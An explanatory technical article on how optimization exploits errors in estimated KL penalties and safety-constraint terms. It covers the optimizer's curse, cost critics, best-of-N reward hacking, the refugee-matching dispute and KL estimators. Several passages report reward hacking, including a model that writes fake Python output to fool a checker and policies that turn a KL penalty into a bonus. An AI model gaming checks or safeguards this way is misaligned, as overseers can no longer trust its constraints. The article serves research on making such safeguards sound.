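# How optimization pressure exploits errors in estimated penalty and constraint terms

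## What are penalty and constraint terms, and why are they estimated?

A penalty term is a weighted quantity subtracted from an optimization objective to discourage solutions in which that quantity is large. A constraint is a limit that every acceptable solution must satisfy. Machine-learning engineers use both as safeguards. For example, they may penalize a chatbot in training for drifting from an earlier version they trust, or require a robot's expected number of collisions to stay below a fixed figure.

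In many of these cases, nobody can compute the penalty or constraint term exactly, so the training program uses an estimate that is too high for some solutions and too low for others. Optimization searches through many solutions for one that scores well, so it may tend to settle on those for which the estimate is too low. The resulting system would then violate its limit even though the estimate is within it.

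### The penalised objective

Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its policy to get more reward. The policy, written $\pi$, gives a probability to each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It might learn to turn the heater on whenever the room is colder than 70°F.

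A language model is also a policy, where the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole text $y$. The model writes the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on the text so far.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains such a model on human judgement. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They ask people to compare its answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, that predicts which answers people prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted reward $r(x,y)$. This last step needs a safeguard, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to the text it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application at OpenAI, therefore subtracted a penalty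 for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over texts that the policy writes. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed, trusted model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Drift itself is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

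$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is based on the ratio of the probability the policy assigns to a text to the probability the reference policy assigns to it. It is the average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every text and positive otherwise, and it grows fast when the policy often produces text that the reference policy would hardly ever produce.

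Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio is then 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, and the KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, human ratings were poor when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

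### The constrained objective and the Lagrange multiplier

A penalty sets a price on something undesirable and leaves the amount open. Sometimes the amount is what matters. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a collision that costs an agent 100 points: the agent may still choose to collide if it expects more than 100 points elsewhere. The alternative is to keep reward and cost apart and put a limit on cost:

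$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward of a policy over time, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. A standard way to solve this problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty whose weight can change:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$. The update raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under budget. Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

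An exercise in the same book compares two policies under a cost budget of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. With multiplier $\lambda$, the first scores $90-4\lambda$ and the second scores $70+3\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the first policy scores higher, though it is over budget. As long as training stays with that policy, the cost exceeds the budget and $\lambda$ keeps rising. Once $\lambda$ passes 20/7, or about 2.9, the second policy scores higher.

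For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest, $J_R-\lambda J_C$, is the penalised objective with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used both forms. They found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and had the program adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. With this method, an error in the measured divergence also changes the weight of the penalty.

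### Four safeguards that resist exact computation

In language model training, the safeguard is the KL penalty, and computing it exactly requires a sum over all possible texts. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of only 24 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,257 that already allows about $7\times10^{112}$ different texts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes the usual method, which is to have the policy write some texts and estimate the penalty from those. This works because the probability of any one text is easy to compute under both the policy and the reference model.

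**Diffusion language models** do not write from left to right. The common masked version starts from a row of blanks and fills in a few at each step until none remain (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). Google, NVIDIA and the company Inception have all released diffusion language models. Developers may want to use the same KL penalty with these models, but they cannot feasibly compute even the probability of a single text exactly. A huge number of routes through partly filled versions can lead to the same text, and *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact log-likelihood requires a sum over all of them. In diffusion models with continuous noise, such as image generators, the sum becomes an integral.

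The standard substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a computable quantity that is never above the true log-likelihood. For a text $x$ Kuleshov and colleagues give it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ELBO}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Big[\tfrac{1}{t}\log p_\theta(x\mid z_t)\Big]$$

To compute the ELBO, one picks a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 at random, masks each token with probability $t$ to get $z_t$, and takes the log-probability that the model $p_\theta$ assigns to the missing tokens. One then divides by $t$ to correct for how much was missing, and averages the result over many such draws.

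In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from records of past decisions and cannot try new actions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the examples of clinical trials and online education, where experiments on real patients and students could do harm. The safeguard is pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as subtracting from each action's estimated value a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Ideally the penalty would be large enough to cover the actual error, but that error is unknown for actions absent from the data because their outcomes were never observed.

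**Safety constraints.** The safeguard is the limit $J_C(\pi)\le d$ on a total cost that lies mostly in the future. Whether a robot's next movement is safe depends on everything the robot does afterwards. Programs commonly predict the total cost with a cost critic, a function learned from past experience. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) build their method in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* around the errors in these predictions.

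### The estimate gap

To compare errors across these settings it helps to have one measure with one sign. Let $C(\pi)$ be the true penalty or cost of a policy and $\widehat{C}(\pi)$ the estimate that the optimizer works with. The estimate gap is

$$g(\pi)=C(\pi)-\widehat{C}(\pi)$$

with both quantities taken at the same policy. A positive gap means that the safeguard reads too low, so the policy is worse than it appears. A negative gap means that the safeguard reads too high, which costs some performance but does not hide a violation.

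A car's speedometer is an everyday example of an estimate used to meet a constraint. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025) forbids it to show less than the true speed and, at the test speeds, lets it overstate the true speed by at most 10% plus 4 km/h. At a true 120 km/h, the display may read anything from 120 to 136 km/h, so the gap between true and displayed speed (true minus displayed) is between −16 and 0 km/h. A driver who keeps the displayed speed at or below the limit is therefore not speeding. If the speedometer instead read 110 km/h at a true 120, the gap would be +10 km/h, and a driver who relied on it to obey a 110 km/h limit would be speeding.

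Most estimates used in machine learning have no such one-sided rule. In the earlier example, the policy with a reward of 90 has a cost of 12 against a budget of 8. If the cost critic underestimates that cost by 5, predicting 7, the multiplier falls when it should rise, and training ends with the policy that is 50% over budget. Much smaller errors can have the same effect when the true cost is close to the limit. Wu and colleagues observe that an estimate of reward may be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the program has to compare an estimate of cost with a fixed number.

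The gap measures only the error of the estimate. A penalty with no gap can still be the wrong penalty, for instance if harmful texts lie close to the reference policy.

### Four sources of error

One source of error is the finite sample. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the true KL divergence is 0.37. Suppose we estimate it by averaging the log-ratio over ten answers from the policy. About 35% of the time, all ten are A and the estimate is too high, at 0.59. About 7% of the time, three or more are B and the estimate is negative, although a KL divergence never is. The error of the average shrinks with more samples. This plain average is known as k1, and two other formulas, k2 and k3, behave differently.

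More samples do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. In large training runs, one copy of the policy often generates texts while another is being trained, so the texts come from a slightly outdated policy. If the outdated copy gave A a probability of 0.8 and the current one gives 0.9, the average log-ratio would converge to 0.15 as more answers were drawn. Shah and colleagues point out that every method of applying the penalty they examine is biased under these conditions.

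In principle, weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one corrects the mismatch. Over long sequences, these weights become extreme. Jiang and Xie consider using data from a policy that chose between two actions at random to evaluate a policy whose choice is fixed. Each step doubles the weight of a record whose actions still match the fixed policy's. After 20 steps, only about one record in a million matches, and the estimate depends entirely on those records.

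Replacing a quantity with a bound on it causes an error that would remain even with unlimited samples from the right distribution. The ELBO is never above the true log-likelihood, but the error in a KL estimate can have either sign because the estimate subtracts one log-likelihood from another. Suppose that the true values for some text are −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference policy, a difference of 5, and that the bounds are −44 and −46, a difference of 2. The penalty for this text is then too low by 3. If the reference policy's bound were the looser one, the penalty would be too high. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood as non-negligible. It adds that training programs may estimate the ELBO itself from as few as four masked copies of a text, which introduces sampling error as well.

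The remaining source is a learned function used outside its data. A neural network returns a number for any input, including actions and states unlike anything in its training set, with no sign that the number is a guess. In offline reinforcement learning, errors in these guesses can also spread, as *SMAC* (2026) explains. The program learns the value of one action from its own estimate of the value of the next one, and the policy may pick a next action that the data do not contain. If that estimate is too high, the error passes into the value of the earlier action, and the policy learns to choose the bad action more often. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives two reasons why a learned function ends up outside its data. A new policy reaches situations that the old one did not, and maximising expected return itself shifts the inputs on which the function has to be right.

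## Why would optimization find the errors in an estimate?

An optimizer ranks solutions by their estimates, so an error that makes a solution look better than it is also makes the optimizer more likely to choose it. This happens even when the errors are random and cancel out over all solutions, and the optimizer needs no information about where the errors are.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of exactly zero. An analyst estimates each value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average if she repeated it many times. But she picks the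 option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, even though its true value is zero.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options, but increasingly slowly. In standard deviations of the error, it is 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often chosen for its true value rather than its error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average disappointment is 0.54 when the spacing is one standard deviation of the error. It falls to 0.07 when the spacing is three, and the analyst then picks the truly best option 98% of the time.

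Errors that all the options share do not cause the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner usually looks better than it is. If both estimates always have the same error, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

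Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, that option may still be the best bet, and only the forecast of its value is too optimistic. The forecast matters more with a constraint, because it also determines whether the solution counts as acceptable.

### The lowest of many noisy costs

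Thrun and Schwartz had already described the effect in machine learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They studied Q-learning, a method that updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow it. If $n$ following actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $\varepsilon\,(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. For five actions, that is two thirds of $\varepsilon$. This error can build up from step to step. In a simulated robot task with a maximum final reward of 1, one of their networks often learned values too high by 10 or more.

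For costs the effect runs the other way, because the optimizer looks for the lowest estimate. Let $C_i$ be the true cost of option $i$ and $\widehat{C}_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, and let $j$ be the option that is truly cheapest. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for $j$. Averaging over the errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \widehat{C}_i\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{C}_j\big]=C_j=\min_i C_i$$

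So the lowest estimated cost is, on average, at or below the lowest true cost, $C_j$. The option the optimizer picks has a true cost of at least $C_j$, so its average estimate gap (true cost minus estimated cost) is zero or positive. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to explain why cost critics underestimate costs in its experiments.

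Suppose an engineer sets a cost limit of 1.0 for a design, but every candidate has a true cost of 1.2. Her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A candidate wrongly passes only if its estimate is too low by at least two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates passes is $1-0.977^n$.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes | Average lowest estimate |
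|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.95 |

The estimator is equally accurate in every row. An engineer who tested it on randomly chosen candidates would find that it wrongly approves about one in 44, and might consider that safe enough. If she then used it to search over 100 candidates, she would almost always end up with a design that breaks the limit.

Even if she picks the fastest design that passes, rather than the one with the lowest cost, she will choose a design whose cost is underestimated. Any design that passes has a true cost of 1.2 and an estimate of at most 1.0, so the gap is at least 0.2. The average gap is 0.24 among designs that pass, although it is zero over all candidates.

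Candidates whose cost is harder to estimate also pass more often. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for some candidates, those pass 16% of the time, about seven times as often as the others. A search over both kinds would therefore tend to return a design the engineer knows little about.

### Following the slope of an error

Most machine-learning programs do not compare a list of finished candidates. They start from one policy and change its parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction most improves the objective. Errors in the estimate affect this direction too. Suppose the program maximises reward $R$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times the estimated cost. The estimated cost is the true cost minus the gap $g$, so

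$$R-\lambda\widehat{C}=R-\lambda C+\lambda g$$

The program therefore maximises the intended objective plus $\lambda$ times the gap. With step size $\eta$, each update changes the parameters by $\eta(\nabla R-\lambda\nabla C+\lambda\nabla g)$, where $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the parameters. The last term points in the direction that raises the gap fastest. A small step leaves the gap larger by $\eta\lambda\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$, which is never negative, than a step that uses the exact cost.

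For example, suppose that one parameter $v$ controls how often a chatbot uses a certain phrase. The phrase affects neither the reward nor the true penalty, so optimizing with the exact penalty would leave $v$ unchanged. But the estimated penalty falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in $v$. With $\lambda=1$ and a step size of 0.1, each step raises $v$ by 0.05 and the gap between the true and estimated penalties by 0.025. After 100 steps, the estimated penalty is 2.5 too low.

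At a fixed $\lambda$, an error in the estimate affects the direction of training only through its slope, so an estimate that is too low by the same amount everywhere doesn't change that direction. It can still cause a violation when the program compares the estimate with a limit. But even an error that is small on average can have a steep slope in some direction.

Gao and colleagues give a related result for policies that learn from a cost critic. They compare the policy produced by one small update based on the true cost with the policy produced by one based on the critic's estimate. If the estimate is not too high on average for the first policy, it is too low, or at best exactly right, for the second.

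### Persistent error, fresh noise and gradient bias

Training can keep climbing such a slope only if the error is persistent, meaning that it is the same every time the program evaluates a given solution. A fixed learned model has errors of this kind. Training can move towards them over thousands of steps, and evaluating a solution again gives the same wrong number.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise. In one version, the benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose to a maximum at 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate over almost the whole range, but its highest point is at a dose of 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and the true benefit is zero. A second analyst with separate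 data would get the same line and confirm the first analyst's choice of dose.

Fresh noise is zero-mean error that changes at every evaluation. A direction that looks good by chance at one training step will probably not look good at the next, so over many steps the errors mostly cancel. But they do not cancel if the program evaluates each candidate once and keeps the best one. The table in the engineer's example applies to both persistent and fresh errors. If she evaluates every candidate four times and averages the results, the standard deviation of fresh noise halves and the chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes falls from 90% to 0.3%, whereas with persistent error the chance stays at 90%.

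In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in language-model training. They trained two models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a reward of 1 if a checking program accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. They made the checker unreliable in various ways. These are errors in the reward, but a reward that is too high affects the objective in the same way as a penalty that is too low.

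Random errors at moderate rates slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy, as one would expect from the average rewards. If the checker wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, but training still favors good answers.

Consistent errors did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. In another run, the checker accepted any text containing the word "python", and one of the models learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that the resulting accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.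 When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

A persistent error is not always exploitable, though. The model did not learn to use a trigger word that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training. If the policy never encounters an error, training cannot reinforce exploiting it.

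The sign of the error matters too. Training moves away from solutions that look worse than they are, so such errors do little harm as long as there are other good solutions. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the model stopped using the format and reached about the same accuracy as with an accurate checker.

Fresh, independent random errors can do harm even when optimization doesn't exploit them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, such errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. The experiment used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, and part of the drop may have occurred because the training method lacked a stabilising step.

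Gradient bias is a different problem, because it can occur with no estimate gap. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$, a reward of $2\theta$ and a penalty of $\theta^2$. The best value is $\theta=1$, where the penalty is 1. Now suppose the program always computes the penalty correctly, but a mistake in the training code gives the penalty's slope as $\theta$ instead of $2\theta$. Training then continues until $\theta=2$, where the penalty is 4, because the wrong slope makes the penalty half as strong as intended. Training has not exploited an error in the estimate, since the estimate is still correct at $\theta=2$.

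### Evidence of exploitation

An estimated penalty or constraint term that is too low at the end of training does not by itself prove exploitation, because the estimate may be too low everywhere, without the optimizer having selected for the error. There would be a good case for exploitation if the gap between the true and estimated values also grew as optimization got stronger, and if it were larger than the gap at comparable solutions that the optimizer did not select.

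In *best-of-N* sampling, a program draws $N$ candidates, scores each with a learned model and uses the one with the highest score. Raising $N$ strengthens the optimization, which makes it easy to observe how the error grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method to models that choose a robot's actions from camera images and instructions, using scores for both safety and task success. As $N$ grew, the selected actions increasingly had scores that were too optimistic. Picking at random among the high-scoring candidates, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly. Too much randomness wasted the useful information in the scores, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

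*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) defines a "hacking threshold" for this kind of selection. Stronger selection improves the true reward up to the threshold, but beyond it only distorts the output further. True reward can rise for a while even as the gap between estimated and true reward grows, so an early improvement in real performance does not rule out exploitation.

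The comparison with unselected solutions is needed because training also moves a policy away from familiar data, where an estimate may get worse for every solution, including those nobody optimized. Suppose the gap is 0.3 at the end of training. If other policies equally far from the reference policy, with similar rewards, also have an average gap of 0.3, the estimate is poor in that whole region. If their average gap is 0.05, selection probably accounts for most of the difference. In the engineer's example, this comparison would give a gap of 0.24 for the designs that pass and about zero for the rest.

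The experiments of Egashira and colleagues include another control, in which the checker's errors were random. Its error rates then stayed constant by design, since nothing the model wrote could affect them. When the errors were consistent, the rate of wrongly accepted answers could rise as the model learned to produce the kind of answer that the checker wrongly accepts.

### Shrinking the estimates

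Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a very good estimate with suspicion and move it towards what one would have expected beforehand. This is known as Bayesian shrinkage. Suppose that the true costs of candidates are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The best guess of a candidate's true cost is then

$$\widetilde{C}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\big(\widehat{C}-m\big)$$

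The noisier the estimates are compared with the real differences between candidates, the more they shrink toward the average. Suppose an engineer knows that true costs average 1.2, and that both the true costs and her errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. She then moves each estimate halfway to 1.2. A candidate with an estimate of 0.98 gets a corrected cost of 1.09 and fails, and only an estimate of 0.80 or less would pass. If all true costs were exactly 1.2, as in the earlier example, every estimate would shrink to 1.2 and no candidate would pass.

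Shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins labeled with their estimated contents. One box is reliably labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. Someone who shrinks the unreliable estimates enough will choose the box labeled 50 over the one labeled 60.

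If the assumed distributions are correct, choosing by corrected estimates removes the expected disappointment. But the formula requires those probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" If the engineer wrongly believes that costs average 1.0, she corrects the estimate of 0.98 to 0.99 and approves the design. Mudd and colleagues (2025) study online experiments in which companies test many changes and keep those that seem to work. They propose a form of shrinkage that depends less on the assumed distribution.

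In machine learning, the size of the error is often just as hard to know. Evaluating the same solution repeatedly can show how large the noise is if it changes each time, but can't show the size of an error that stays the same. For solutions unlike any in the data, there may be no true values to compare the estimates with. Training also produces new solutions, which a distribution fitted to earlier ones may not describe.

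### The refugee-matching dispute

It can be hard to tell whether the curse has affected a real result, as a 2026 dispute about refugee resettlement shows. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign many arriving refugees to cities. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using a model to predict each person's chance of finding work in each city, and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. They estimated the benefit from the same model's predictions. Estimates made this way, in their study and a later one, ranged from 22% to 75% more refugees in work.

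Bastani and colleagues tested this way of measuring the benefit on simulated refugees and 43 simulated cities, with characteristics similar to the real ones. A person's chance of work depended half on the person and half on the city, and each city affected everyone's chances equally. No assignment could therefore raise the expected employment rate when every city was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 new ones, and repeated this 250 times. The models predicted gains of around 60%, though the true gain was zero.

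Checking the assignment with new models, trained on resampled data, did not reliably remove the false gain. For one type of model, the gain was as large as before. Bastani and colleagues believe this type of model could not capture how the refugees' characteristics affected employment, so the retrained versions repeated the original's errors. They show that regularization, which keeps a model simple so that it does not fit noise, can also cause persistent errors. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B, and those with more education found work more often. The data barely show whether education helps everywhere or only in B, and a regularized model may split the effect between the two explanations. It then wrongly predicts a benefit from sending educated people to B. Models trained on separate data make the same split, so they repeat the error.

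The practice is common in research on data-driven decisions. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 such papers from *Management Science* and found that 53 measured the benefit of a decision with a predictive model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decision.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Past assignments had been close to random, so some refugees had by chance gone to the city the algorithm would have chosen. The researchers measured how many of these refugees found work, giving more weight to those whose assignment had been less likely. This method, inverse probability weighting, does not use the model's predictions of employment.

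In the data from the 2018 study, 33.7% of refugees found work. The model predicted that its assignment would raise that share by 13.2 percentage points. The estimated gain was 14.2 points using weighting alone and 9.6 points using weighting combined with the model's predictions. Results were similar in most other variants, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original gains did not come from the curse.

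This is evidence against a large false gain, but it is imprecise. Few refugees had happened to go to the recommended city, so the 95% confidence interval for the 14.2-point gain runs from −0.4 to 28.8. In a second dataset, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The intervals for several other variants exclude zero, but an exaggeration of a few points would be hard to detect in any of them.

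The two studies are compatible. Bastani and colleagues say their simulations show that the method would report a gain whether or not there was one, not that the real assignments were ineffective. The two groups disagree more about regularization. Bastani and colleagues say it can create false differences between cities. Bansak and colleagues suggest that in their models it instead pulled predictions towards the average, and so understated how much the best matches would help. One of their two models was also Bayesian, with shrinkage built in.

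## Can a language model push its estimated KL penalty below the true value?

A language model can push its estimated KL penalty below the true value if the text used for the estimate is not sampled from the model's own probabilities. The estimate can even become negative, which rewards the model for drifting away from the reference policy. How far the estimate can fall depends on its formula and on how the training program generates text.

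### Three formulas for the estimate

Training programs usually compute a number for each token the policy has written and add these numbers up over the text. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for that number. Let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ be the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's. Then

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

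The first, k1, is the plain log-ratio. It is positive for tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative for tokens that are less likely. k2 squares the log-ratio, which removes the sign. k3 adds $r-1$ to k1. This added term averages zero over samples from the policy, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=1$, so k3 has the same average as k1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, because $\log r$ is never greater than $r-1$.

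Suppose a policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.193.

| Formula | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

On average, k1 and k3 are correct, while k2 is about 11% too low. Individual k1 values vary much more than individual k2 or k3 values.

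The estimators differ most in noise when the policy has hardly moved. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart, for which the true KL divergence is 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the means were 1 apart, k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1, with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the true value compared with 2 times, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

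k3 can also be the noisier formula. If the policy gives A 0.999 and B 0.001, and the reference policy still gives each 0.5, the true KL divergence is 0.69. About 90% of batches of 100 tokens contain no B at all. In those batches k3 averages 0.19, far too low, while k1 averages 0.69. A single B adds 493 to the sum of k3, which is how the formula comes out right in the long run.

It is therefore normal for k1 to be negative for a single token, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that a sample average can be negative too. But with enough samples from the policy itself, the average must approach the true KL divergence. If the average stays clearly below zero over large batches, either the samples or the probabilities are wrong.

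### Samples from another distribution

All these properties require the tokens to come from the policy whose probability is in the formula. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result for tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but "no longer estimates either KL divergence".

In the earlier example, an outdated copy of the policy gave A a probability of 0.8 where the current policy gives 0.9, and k1 averaged 0.15 instead of the true 0.37. k3 averages 0.59 over the same text, which is too high. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* model report (2025) corrects k3 by multiplying its value for each token by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. The ratios are 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, and the corrected average is 0.37, which matches the true value.

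For k1, the error has a simple form. Let $q$ be the distribution that the text really comes from. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the written text has drifted from the reference policy, and the second measures how badly the policy's probabilities describe that text. In the example, the terms are 0.193 and 0.044, and subtracting the second from the first gives about 0.15. A policy can thus lower its k1 penalty either by writing text more like the reference policy's, as the developers intended, or by making its own probabilities describe its text less accurately.

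### How the penalty becomes a bonus

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes a case of the second kind. The FAQ is part of the guide to TRL, its software library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Since the program subtracts the penalty from the reward, a negative estimate increases the reward. The FAQ names two settings that make negative estimates possible. One is a minimum length, which prevents the generator from choosing the end token until the text is long enough. The other is top-k sampling, which chooses only among the $k$ most likely tokens.

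Suppose the generator cannot choose the end token for the first 20 tokens. At each position, the reference policy gives the end token a probability of 0.1 and two other tokens 0.45 each. The trained policy starts with the same probabilities, but training raises the end token to 0.98 and lowers the others to 0.01 each. The generator still picks each of the other two tokens half the time, so the text does not change. But k1 for each of the 20 tokens is now $\log(0.01/0.45)$, or −3.81. The estimate totals −76, and with $\beta=0.1$ the policy receives a bonus of 7.6.

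The true KL divergence at each position is 2.16, so the estimate is too low by about 6 per token. In the formula above, the forced text has drifted by only 0.105, while the mismatch between that text and the policy's probabilities is 3.912. Running the model without a minimum length would reveal the policy's drift, because the model would return an empty answer 98% of the time.

Versions of the guide differ on which way the end token's probability has to move. In the *Training FAQ*, the policy gives the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes a version with the two reversed. The quoted version is correct. If the end token has probability $e$ and the other two share the rest equally, k1 for a forced token is $\log\big((1-e)/0.9\big)$, which falls without limit as $e$ approaches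 1. If $e$ drops to 0 instead, k1 rises to 0.105, and the total penalty over the 20 tokens is 0.21.

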